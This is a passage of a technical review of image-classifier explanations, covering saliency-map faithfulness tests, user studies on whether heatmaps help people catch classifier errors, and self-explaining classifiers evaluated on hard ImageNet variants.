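The people in the 2020 study faced a similar situation when they saw dogs whose breeds were not among the classifier's labels. They declined to recommend the classifier mainly because they could see that its labels were wrong, and the heatmaps played little part. Someone who can't tell a Tyrannosaurus from a triceratops could not spot a wrong label this way, and the researchers doubt that the result extends to tasks in which people have no expertise.

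The empty skies and forests from the same study are a better starting point. A sky without a bird has no correct label for a network that classifies only birds and dogs, so the sky itself must cause the network's answer. But these pictures are too easy a test for a heatmap because they contain only background. A tester could make them harder by placing a chair in front of the sky. If the network outputs "bird" for this picture and "dog" for the same chair in front of bamboo, the background determined the answer. A faithful heatmap should then mark the background and leave the chair mostly blank.

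### From planted cues to natural failures

Most planted cues are simple, strong and confined to one place, whereas errors on ImageNet-A may involve the background, pose, object size and texture at once. Finding a watermark is therefore an easier test of a method than explaining the error on the stingray photograph.

Failing on planted cues is more informative, but it isn't conclusive. Zhang's team argues that a method that is unfaithful in a controlled setting may be unreliable elsewhere. This is a fair warning, although some failures come from the setting itself. SMERF's small box is only 4 pixels wide, which puts a coarse method such as Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Coarseness would matter much less for a sea floor that fills half the picture.

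Some of SMERF's difficulties have counterparts in natural hard images. As its pictures contained more objects, heatmaps assigned more importance to irrelevant ones, even when the rule stayed the same. ImageNet-A pictures also tend to be crowded, so faithful explanations of the classifier may be harder to get for them. Fatima and colleagues found that a network relies more on the background when the object is small. This resembles SMERF's complex rules, in which the importance of one thing also depends on another. No method handled those rules reliably.

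The blur results also apply to errors caused by texture or colour. A heatmap of a misclassified fox cannot show which of the two caused the error. Heatmaps also cannot show that a problem began in the training labels. In 2020, Adebayo's team trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped, and its heatmaps of the affected training pictures looked much the same as those from a network trained with correct labels.

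Heatmaps are more useful for checking a specific suspicion. If a tester thinks that a classifier mistakes feeders for hummingbirds, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps for pictures that contain a feeder, with "hummingbird" as the target label. The tester should then remove the feeder and see whether the prediction changes, because a map can mark something the classifier doesn't rely on, as normal networks' maps did with tags. A map that doesn't mark the feeder doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it.

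All these image experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those by the Adebayo, Zhou, Kim and Zhang teams used convolutional networks. Their results may not hold for transformers such as CLIP ViT-L/14, which recognise many of the pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

Testers could also plant a cue in a network and then examine the network on hard pictures. They could shuffle the labels of ordinary photographs as Zhou's team did, tie one label to a watermark, and later add the watermark to sketches or ImageNet-A photographs. They would have to check again, on the new pictures, how often adding the watermark switches the prediction. If it still switches nearly every one, a faithful map should mark the watermark on these pictures too. If it switches only half, the network bases some predictions on other features, and the tester no longer knows what each map should mark.

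## Whether explanations help people predict and catch errors

Researchers test whether explanations are useful by giving people a task, such as guessing which label a classifier chose or deciding whether its label is right. They then compare people who see explanations with people who don't.

A higher score on hard images can be misleading, because someone who rejects every label catches every error. A study therefore has to report how often people accept the classifier's correct labels as well as how often they reject its wrong ones.

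### A guessing game on ImageNet-A

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked 160 people to predict how a ResNet-50 had labeled photographs. Each trial showed a photograph and two labels, and the participant chose the one they thought the network had given. For each of 30 categories, the team picked an ordinary ImageNet photograph that the network got right, another that it got wrong, and an ImageNet-A photograph that it got wrong. They had to drop one of the 90 trials, leaving 89.

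When the network was wrong, the two options were its prediction and the true label. For an ImageNet-A image of an accordion, for example, people chose between "accordion" and "breastplate". When the network was right, the options were the true label and the label the network most often confused with it.

The team split the participants into four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, saliency maps, example photographs, or both maps and examples. They made the maps and chose the examples with their own framework, Bayesian Teaching, which selects information that would lead a simulated learner to the classifier's label. For each trial, they trained the simulated learner on random sets of four photographs, two for each label, and used the first set that made it give the classifier's label a probability above 0.8. The simulated learner was a modified ResNet-50 network, so the examples that led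 it to the classifier's label would not necessarily lead a person there.

Folke and colleagues report their results as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct guess. Without explanations, the log-odds for ImageNet-A were −1.06, or a probability of 26%. Saliency maps added 1.01, raising the log-odds to −0.05, or 49%. The table converts all the fitted values this way, so its percentages are estimates for a typical participant and category, not raw scores from the paper.

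| Explanation | ImageNet-A, network wrong | ImageNet, network wrong | ImageNet, network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

When the network was wrong, people without explanations predicted its answer correctly much less often than the 50% expected by chance, probably because they assumed it would classify the images as they did and so chose the true label. Saliency maps weakened this assumption, but only enough to bring people to about chance on ImageNet-A.

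On ImageNet-A, the paper's coefficients for improved performance are 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, a ratio of 2.2. In probabilities, the gains are 23 and 10 percentage points. The paper, however, says that maps improved performance about four times as much as examples did.

Maps helped people more with ImageNet-A errors than with ordinary ones. Folke and colleagues suggest that the network attends to more unusual features in ImageNet-A pictures, and that the maps show this. Cropping experiments by Li's team make this plausible, but Folke's team did not measure which parts of the images their maps highlighted.

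### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People could do better on the network's errors without understanding the network any better. If maps simply make them trust it less, they will choose the odd label more often, whether or not the network did. Their accuracy will then rise on images the network gets wrong and fall on images it gets right.

One way to separate the two effects is to add the log-odds for the two kinds of trial:

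$$D = \ln\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{1-p_{\text{right}}} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{1-p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability of a correct guess when the network is right, and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability when it is wrong. If suspicion of the network raises the log-odds for $p_{\text{wrong}}$ by as much as it lowers the log-odds for $p_{\text{right}}$, $D$ stays the same. $D$ rises if an explanation helps people tell the network's errors from its correct answers.

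With ImageNet-A as the source of errors, $D$ is 2.52 without explanations, 2.83 with maps, 1.43 with examples and 1.86 with both. The gain from maps is small. If maps had only made people more suspicious, by enough to reach 49% on ImageNet-A, people would have scored 93% on the photographs the network got right. They scored 95%, so better judgement accounts for about two points. This could be chance, because the gain of 0.31 has an uncertainty of at least about 0.22, based on the published standard errors.

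Examples made people worse at telling the two cases apart. If the examples had only made people more suspicious, they would have scored 96% on the correct photographs, but they scored 88%.

The correct trials and the ImageNet-A trials are not fully comparable. On correct trials, the false option resembles the true one, but on ImageNet-A trials the two can be as different as an accordion and a breastplate. ImageNet-A pictures also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and a ResNet-50 classifies too few of them correctly for them to be used in the correct trials. When both kinds of trial use ordinary ImageNet photographs, which removes the difference in source, $D$ is 2.61 without explanations and 2.63 with maps. On ordinary photographs, the maps seem to have made people slightly more suspicious but otherwise added nothing.

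The mix of trials also rewarded people for expecting errors, since the network was wrong in 59 of the 89. Someone who recognised every object and always chose the other label would have scored 66%. According to the fitted values, people scored about 50% overall without explanations and 63% with maps. If the network had been right on three quarters of the pictures, as a ResNet-50 is on ImageNet, these scores would have been about 80% and 82%, and people with examples would have scored only 74%.

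### When people know that the label is wrong

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether heatmaps explain a classifier's errors to people who already know it has made a mistake. They showed online workers a misclassified ImageNet photograph and its true label, and asked which of five incorrect labels the classifier had given. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the time.

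Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the picture. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the prediction. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without heatmaps and 0.73 with them. The second experiment was stricter, because both groups saw the same 200 photographs and no one could be in both groups. Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by probable cause, as this table of the second experiment's results shows.

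| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only part of the object | 44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Confused similar-looking things | 112 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Relied on background or context | 18 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| True label may be wrong | 6 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| All | 200 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

With four random labels as the alternatives, people could pick the one that best matched the object's appearance. The heatmaps may have distracted them from doing this, which would explain the drop for similar-looking things.

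The drop for background errors is more surprising, because heatmaps should be most useful there. For example, the classifier labelled one photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", though no curtain was visible. A heatmap that marks the bathroom fittings should make that label easier to guess. This group had only 18 photographs, but accuracy fell by a similar amount in the first experiment, from 0.75 to 0.54.

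This result and the one from Folke's team are consistent if heatmaps mainly make people suspicious. Heatmaps raised scores when people didn't know whether the network was wrong, and lowered them when people knew. However, the studies used different heatmaps and different numbers of options, and five maps at once may have been too many to read. Shen and Huang also suggest that heatmap methods may work poorly on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

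### Learning from examples with heatmaps

People might instead learn general rules from heatmaps that they can apply to new pictures. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. For each new picture, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12, but nobody saw a heatmap for the new picture.

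The team made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through the layers to the pixels. They chose test pictures with intermediate scores because pilot participants had found high scores easy to predict and scores near the detection threshold almost impossible to predict.

People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network was wrong on 8 of the 14 pictures, so someone who always predicted an error would have scored 57%.

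Across all the groups, people predicted 79.4% of correct detections but only 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of missed animals. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 42.9% of the pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about each type of outcome, partly because they left out pictures in which the network correctly found no animal. The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher prediction rates for the two kinds of error, perhaps because those rates cover only the people with heatmaps.

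The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When asked what the network responded to, people with maps named things a map can mark, such as legs or ears, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. This focus may be a drawback, since brightness or contrast can cause an error without appearing at any one place on a map. The maps didn't change how confident people were in their predictions.

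Colin and colleagues also tested people on new pictures without explanations, and their larger study, with 1,150 participants, suggests when people can learn from heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures, then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new ones. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the methods.

| Explanation while learning | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
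|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The most useful method depends on the task. Grad-CAM was best when the classifier relied on the background, perhaps because a coarse map is enough to highlight snow. On leaves, where the important features include veins and edges, plain gradients did as well as any other method.

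The fox task is the closest of the three to a hard test set, and no method raised accuracy on it. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports their view that knowing where the evidence lies is not enough, but the study compared only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways.

Compared with people who saw no explanations, people who saw maps that didn't depend on the classifier did slightly worse on the animals but slightly better on the leaves. The team also concludes from the worse result that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but with about 30 people in each group, such small differences are weak evidence.

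### Accepting or rejecting a label

In practice, a person usually sees the classifier's label and has to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen and colleagues had 320 lay users each make this decision for 30 images. Everyone saw ResNet-34's label and confidence, and four of the five groups also saw an explanation: a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a map from the salient-object detector, or the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the label was right, on a mix in which a third of the images had added noise.

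| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the detector, while their results with the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. A Grad-CAM map was therefore about as useful as the detector's map, which had nothing to do with the classifier. On dogs, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone.

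Separate scores for right and wrong labels help explain these results. On ImageNet photographs without noise, people shown nearest neighbours accepted 89% of correct labels, up from 86%, and rejected 63% of wrong labels, up from 61%. Since both rose, people seem to have judged a little better rather than just become more or less trusting. The sum $D$ rose from 2.22 to 2.67, but with about 300 answers of each kind per group, some of this increase may be chance.

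On dogs, the same kind of explanation made people more trusting. They accepted 80% of the correct labels instead of 75%, but rejected only 33% of the wrong ones instead of 42%. The three photographs of the predicted breed often looked almost the same as the dog in the picture, so a wrong label seemed well supported. On ImageNet, the nearest photographs could reveal an error by looking obviously different from the picture. For example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", but the bird lacked the blue and orange markings of real lorikeets.

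### Confident mistakes are the hardest to catch

The next table shows the share of labels that people judged correctly at each of Nguyen's difficulty levels, using the ImageNet photographs without noise. "Hard" means that the classifier's confidence is misleading.

| Explanation | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Medium, right | Medium, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
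| Confidence only | 92% | 79% | 89% | 59% | 76% | 43% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 78% | 90% | 60% | 79% | 40% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 97% | 86% | 84% | 58% | 79% | 37% |
| Salient-object detector | 96% | 83% | 89% | 56% | 67% | 44% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 89% | 87% | 55% | 84% | 45% |

People accepted most of the confident mistakes in the last column, whatever they saw. Each figure in that column is based on only about 100 answers, so the differences between explanations could easily be due to chance. For dogs, people rejected between 15% and 28% of the confident mistakes, and again no explanation clearly helped.

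Nearest neighbours did best when the classifier had low confidence, helping people reject its wrong labels and accept its correct ones. One hard photograph showed a partly hidden African hunting dog. Only people shown nearest neighbours, which were close-ups of the same species, correctly accepted the label.

### The mix of pictures can reverse the result

Easy images are the most common in ordinary use. In ImageNet, 75% of the photographs are easy, 17% are medium and 8% are hard. When the three difficulty levels are weighted by these shares, people who saw only confidence scored 84.79% and people with Grad-CAM scored 88.77%.

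The scores in the table imply that at least 3.4 points of this four-point gain come from easy, correctly labelled photographs, where Grad-CAM users accepted 98% of the labels, compared with 92% for people without maps. Grad-CAM users caught slightly fewer errors overall, so their higher total score is not evidence that the maps would help people catch errors.

The effect is even stronger for dogs. With equal groups and no added noise, people scored 56.7% with nearest neighbours and 58.3% with confidence alone. After the weighting, nearest neighbours had the highest score, at 82.88%. Both calculations used the same people's answers. Nearest neighbours helped with the many easy correct labels and hurt with most kinds of wrong ones.

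The natural mix of correct and wrong labels is suitable if rejecting a correct label does as much harm as missing an error. If missing an error does far more harm, as it might in medicine, a tester should look at the wrong labels separately.

Nguyen's team also tested a simple rule, with no people involved, that accepted a label whenever the classifier's confidence reached a threshold. The rule was right 80.79% of the time on ImageNet, which was worse than people did. On dogs it was right 81.14% of the time, better than every group of people except those shown nearest neighbours, probably because few participants knew the breeds.

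Eleven machine learning researchers took the same ImageNet test, which included noisy images. The six who saw nearest neighbours scored 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 68.0%. Expertise doesn't seem to make Grad-CAM more useful, but the groups were tiny and no experts worked without explanations, so the comparison can't show whether the maps helped them.

A map's localisation score was at best weakly correlated with how accurately people judged the label on that photograph. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on which localisation score was used. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on photographs of dogs, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly when the map had missed the object, presumably because they could see the object for themselves.

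### Mistakes that people agree with

A person who accepts a label that ImageNet counts as wrong is sometimes right. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed five people each ImageNet photograph that a ResNet-101 had misclassified and asked whether the predicted label was relevant. If predictions accepted by at least four of the five people count as correct, the network's error rate falls from 22.69% to 9.47%. More than half of these errors were therefore reasonable answers, often because the picture contained several objects.

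Debatable labels make it harder to measure how well people catch errors. In Nguyen's study, someone who accepted a reasonable label would have lost a point whenever ImageNet listed a different one. The team found debatable labels on about 63% of the medium photographs that people shown nearest neighbours had misjudged. ImageNet-A should have fewer such cases because its makers wanted only obvious mistakes.

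Stock and Cisse also tested whether explanations affect how often people agree with a network's mistakes. They added noise to photographs to make the network misclassify them, then showed people either the whole picture or only the eight regions that LIME ranked highest for the wrong label. Agreement with the wrong label rose from 22.01% to 30.80% when people saw only the regions.

The paper counts this as a benefit because it makes the network's mistakes seem more understandable, but for anyone trying to catch errors, it looks more like a harm. In some cases the regions revealed a real object that matched the label, such as a tripod. In others they only removed the context that would have shown the label was wrong.

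### Trust is not performance

Some studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also tested what people could do with one, in a study of nearly 1,000 participants. (This is a different team from the Kim group that built SMERF.) The study covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to produce their own explanations, using ImageNet and photographs of birds.

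In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The four-way choice is a good test of judgement because exactly one answer is correct, so distrusting every answer doesn't help. It is also harder than real use, because Kim and colleagues hid the label names to stop people from relying on their own knowledge. In practice, people can catch many errors just by reading the label.

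Participants still preferred a classifier with explanations. They said they would switch to one without explanations only if it was between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate. Keeping the less accurate classifier would leave them with more errors unless the explanations helped them catch enough extra errors to make up the difference.

People can even give higher trust ratings to a less accurate classifier. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps for small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles. The maps came from an ordinary network and two networks trained to resist added noise, one of which also smoothed its feature maps. Students rated how much they agreed that they trusted the classification on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the smoothed one. But on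 ordinary test pictures, the ordinary network was right about 90% of the time and the smoothed one about 80%.

Cleaner maps clearly raised the students' trust, even though the network behind those maps made about twice as many mistakes. But the students rated single pictures and did not have to predict or catch errors, so their answers don't show that they would have chosen the worse network after seeing its mistakes.

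### Does the pattern hold more widely?

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps often had no effect and sometimes made people perform worse. The maps usually helped only with the classifier's wrong predictions when the task was about the classifier, and only with its correct predictions when the task was about the image.

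The studies by Folke's and Nguyen's teams roughly follow this pattern. A change in trust could produce the pattern in either direction, since less trust helps people when the classifier is wrong and more trust helps when it is right. But better judgement could also help more with one kind of prediction than the other, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Researchers should report results on both correct and wrong predictions for every group, as Nguyen's team did.

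All the tests of error catching described so far used classifiers from 2021 or earlier, and recent work doesn't seem to have repeated them on ImageNet-A or renditions with newer classifiers. People may still be wrong to assume that a classifier sees what they see. In Reznik's *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people chose between two labels for pictures, some designed to make classifiers disagree. They agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, but with a group of 17 classifiers only 67.3% of the time. The participants saw no explanations, so the study can't show whether a heatmap would have warned them.

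In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether heatmaps contain information that could warn of a classifier's errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one hospital, then also tested them at sites in the USA and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and used this to predict whether the classifier was wrong. No people took part in this error-catching test.

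The classifier's confidence already helped detect errors, and adding the heatmap measure never improved detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, the relation between the measure and correctness reversed between hospitals, so someone who learned at one hospital to trust maps that marked the right place would have been misled at another.

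The measure reduces each map to one number, and a radiologist might notice something that it misses. Even so, Chapagai and colleagues are right to recommend the model's confidence as the main warning signal until a test with real users shows that heatmaps add something. But confidence gives no warning of the confident mistakes that Nguyen's participants often accepted.

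## Self-explaining classifiers judged by accuracy on hard sets

In most of these studies, researchers produced the heatmap or picked the examples after the classifier had chosen its label. A self-explaining classifier produces its explanation as part of choosing the label, for instance by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. Developers of such classifiers also use ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but usually to measure accuracy. They may then cite higher accuracy as a sign that the classifier relies on better evidence.

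### Five matching patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduces two self-explaining classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both build on a nearest-neighbour classifier, kNN. A ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and kNN ranks the ImageNet training images by how closely their lists match the input's. The 20 closest images then vote on the label.

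EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr take the 50 closest pictures and re-rank them before the vote. They divide each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, so it has 49 patches, each with its own list of numbers. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the patches as piles of earth, larger for more important patches. It looks for the cheapest way to turn one picture's piles into the other's. If $d_{ij}$ is the difference between patch $i$ of the input and patch $j$ of the training picture, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them, it minimises the sum of $d_{ij}f_{ij}$ over all pairs. It then keeps only the set $L$ of the five pairs with the largest flows:

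$$d_{\text{EMD}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in L} d_{ij}f_{ij}$$

CHM-Corr first uses a separate network, CHM, to find the counterpart of each input patch in the training picture. It then drops the unimportant patches and adds up the similarities of the five best pairs.

Users see up to five training pictures that have the predicted label, with boxes around the matched patches. In one example, kNN labelled an ibex "parachute" because the photograph had the same clouds and blue sky as parachute pictures. CHM-Corr matched mostly patches on the animal and labelled it "ibex".

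The boxes explain only part of the decision. The shortlist is chosen using features of the whole picture, so if the sky had led to a shortlist of 50 parachutes, matching patches could not have produced the label "ibex". The explanation also omits the pictures that voted for other labels. If eight of the 20 voting pictures show ibexes and seven show parachutes, the user sees only the ibexes and a confidence of 40%.

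### Small gains on renditions and sketches

The table compares the classifiers' accuracy. In the last row, each photograph contains a small circular patch designed to make ResNet-50 answer "toaster".

| Test set | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
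| Adversarial patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |

On ImageNet-R, kNN does no better than ResNet-50, so the whole gain comes from re-ranking. On sketches, kNN provides about half of EMD-Corr's gain. With the toaster patch, kNN provides nearly all of the gain, so the results give little support to the team's explanation that the new classifiers do better there by ignoring the patch.

The team also ran a smaller test with 5,000 pictures from each set. EMD-Corr's gain on ImageNet-R disappeared (35.66%, compared with 35.68% for ResNet-50), and CHM-Corr's fell to half a point. On ImageNet-A, EMD-Corr got 25 pictures right (0.50%) and CHM-Corr got 23 (0.46%), while ResNet-50 got none. kNN got 16 right without matching any patches. These small gains mean little because, as with the cropped photographs, ResNet-50 starts at zero as the model used to filter the pictures.

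### What the boxes did for people

The user study had about 60 people per group and tested each explanation on 300 correct and 300 wrong labels. As in the 2021 study, people judged whether the classifier's label was right. Two groups saw the same training pictures as the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups but without the boxes. The two middle columns of the table cover the bird photographs, and some of their values were calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

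| What people saw | ImageNet accuracy | Correct bird labels accepted | Wrong bird labels rejected | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| kNN neighbours | 75.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 92.9% | 35.4% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.9% | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |
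| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.2% | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation. But each classifier makes different mistakes, so the groups judged different pictures, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Hiding the boxes is a cleaner comparison because the classifier stays the same, and on ImageNet, hiding them made no significant difference.

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they help people reject wrong labels. They do, but they also led people to reject more correct ones. The sum of log-odds, $D$, fell slightly, from 2.08 to 1.95 for CHM-Corr and from 1.97 to 1.74 for EMD-Corr. Both drops are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the boxes did more than make people more likely to reject any label.

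Suspicion helped because half of the labels were wrong, but CHM-Corr gets about 83% of the bird photographs right. If people behaved the same way with labels that accurate, they would score about 84% without the boxes and 81% with them. Accepting every label would score 83%.

Nguyen's team measured robustness on one group of images and usefulness on another. Participants judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, on which the new classifiers are slightly less accurate than ResNet-50. They never saw a rendition or a sketch, so the study can't show whether boxes drawn on a cartoon, for example, would help people.

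### From higher accuracy to a better explanation

Concluding that a more robust classifier gives better explanations requires three premises: the classifier is more accurate under a distribution shift, it is more accurate because it relies less on misleading cues, and relying less on those cues improves its explanations. Nguyen's team doesn't state the whole argument, but it attributes the accuracy gains to ignoring irrelevant patches, such as the sky around an ibex.

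The first premise is less secure on hard sets than on ordinary ones because accuracy varies more by chance between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 ResNet-18s trained with identical settings. Their accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Two such networks would differ by more than 0.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch about one time in twenty. EMD-Corr's gain of 1.27 points is larger, and EMD-Corr uses the same trained network as its baseline, so chance differences in training cannot explain the gain, though it might vary with another ResNet-50.

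The second premise has more alternatives, one of which is that a stronger network produced the gains. In *ConceptScope*, ConvNeXt-Large was the most accurate of the 34 models on both ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes a similar point about ImageNet-R, where the best model used AdvProp but also started from a network with higher ordinary accuracy than the competing model's. A stronger network cannot explain EMD-Corr's gains, because EMD-Corr's ordinary accuracy fell.

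Training data can matter even more. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), ResNet-50s trained with CLIP's method on different collections of captioned pictures ranged from 25% to 60% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Those trained on the ImageNet-Captions collection averaged only 9% to 10% over five shifted sets, compared with 30% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. EMD-Corr is therefore a fairer test than CHM-Corr, because it uses no extra data, while CHM has its own ResNet-101 and learned to match objects from a separate set of annotated pictures.

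Nobody counted how often EMD-Corr's matched patches lay on the object in the pictures that re-ranking corrected. In the closest available evidence, higher accuracy did not require keeping the patches on the object. On bird photographs, CHM-Corr scored 83.27% when its patches could fall anywhere, including the background, and 81.54% when it had to use five body parts chosen from bird identification guides.

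The third premise wrongly equates the quality of the evidence with the quality of the explanation. A map can faithfully show the classifier's reason even when that reason is bad, and it can also misrepresent a good reason. Accuracy does not depend on what the explanation marks.

### Is zooming more interpretable?

MEMO, a method for adapting a network during testing, raises accuracy without explaining anything. It makes 16 altered copies of each test picture, adjusts the network's weights to make its average prediction over the copies more certain, and then classifies the original picture. With the same ResNet-50 baseline as in Nguyen's study, it scored 41.28% on ImageNet-R and 27.63% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its gains over that baseline are about three times EMD-Corr's, even though it produces no explanations, so accuracy under shift is not a measure of explanation quality.

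Taesiri and colleagues replaced MEMO's 13 kinds of alteration, which include rotations and colour changes, with random zooming. They call the result "more interpretable" as well as more accurate. The table gives the average difference from ordinary MEMO over three versions of ResNet-50.

| Test set | Change with zooming only |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | +1.10 points |
| ImageNet-R | −0.21 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.14 points |

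The gain on ImageNet-A is expected given the dataset's framing and centre bias, and most of it comes from one of the three networks. On renditions and sketches, zooming alone was slightly worse than the full mix.

The method is easier to understand because the network processes close-ups and produces a confident answer, but knowing the procedure doesn't explain a particular prediction. The user doesn't learn which of the 16 close-ups mattered, and the network predicts the final label from the whole picture after a change to its weights that no one can interpret.

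As evidence, the team shows Grad-CAM maps for three pictures. For a photograph of a pug, the map marked a kitchen appliance before adaptation and the dog afterwards. But if each map explains the label predicted at the time, the label being explained also changed, and that alone can change a map. A fairer comparison would explain the same label before and after adaptation, using a random sample of images. The paper's main evidence on hard sets is accuracy, and three maps are too few to test the explanations.

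### Training for consistent attributions

A network can also learn to rely on corresponding parts of a picture before and after an alteration. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, ART, which trains a network so that its gradient map for the true label resembles the picture. On CIFAR-10, after the addition of noise designed to disturb the maps, 93% of their most important pixels matched those from before, compared with 40% under ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.26% to 89.84%.

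On pictures altered to fool the classifier, ART reached 37.58% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training reached 44.07% but produced less stable maps. More stable explanations therefore did not mean greater robustness. Rewarding a map for resembling the picture is also risky, because an edge detector would do well by that standard.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses LIMA, the region search from the insertion tests, to guide training. LIMA selects regions of a training picture until they alone give the predicted label a score of 0.7. The team then flips the picture and trains the network so that LIMA would select the mirrored regions in the same order. This extra training uses only pictures that the network labels correctly and confidently, and for which LIMA needs only a small area.

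The next table gives accuracy for a ViT-B/16 transformer. The camera-trap study also tested CGC and DRE, its team's own method.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.44% | 16.00% | 33.73% | 35.43% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.15% | 19.59% | 32.70% | 29.29% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 19.65% | 34.73% | 35.75% |
| DRE | 78.77% | 13.55% | 33.81% | 33.20% |
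| LIMA as teacher | 82.58% | 21.09% | 36.29% | 36.74% |

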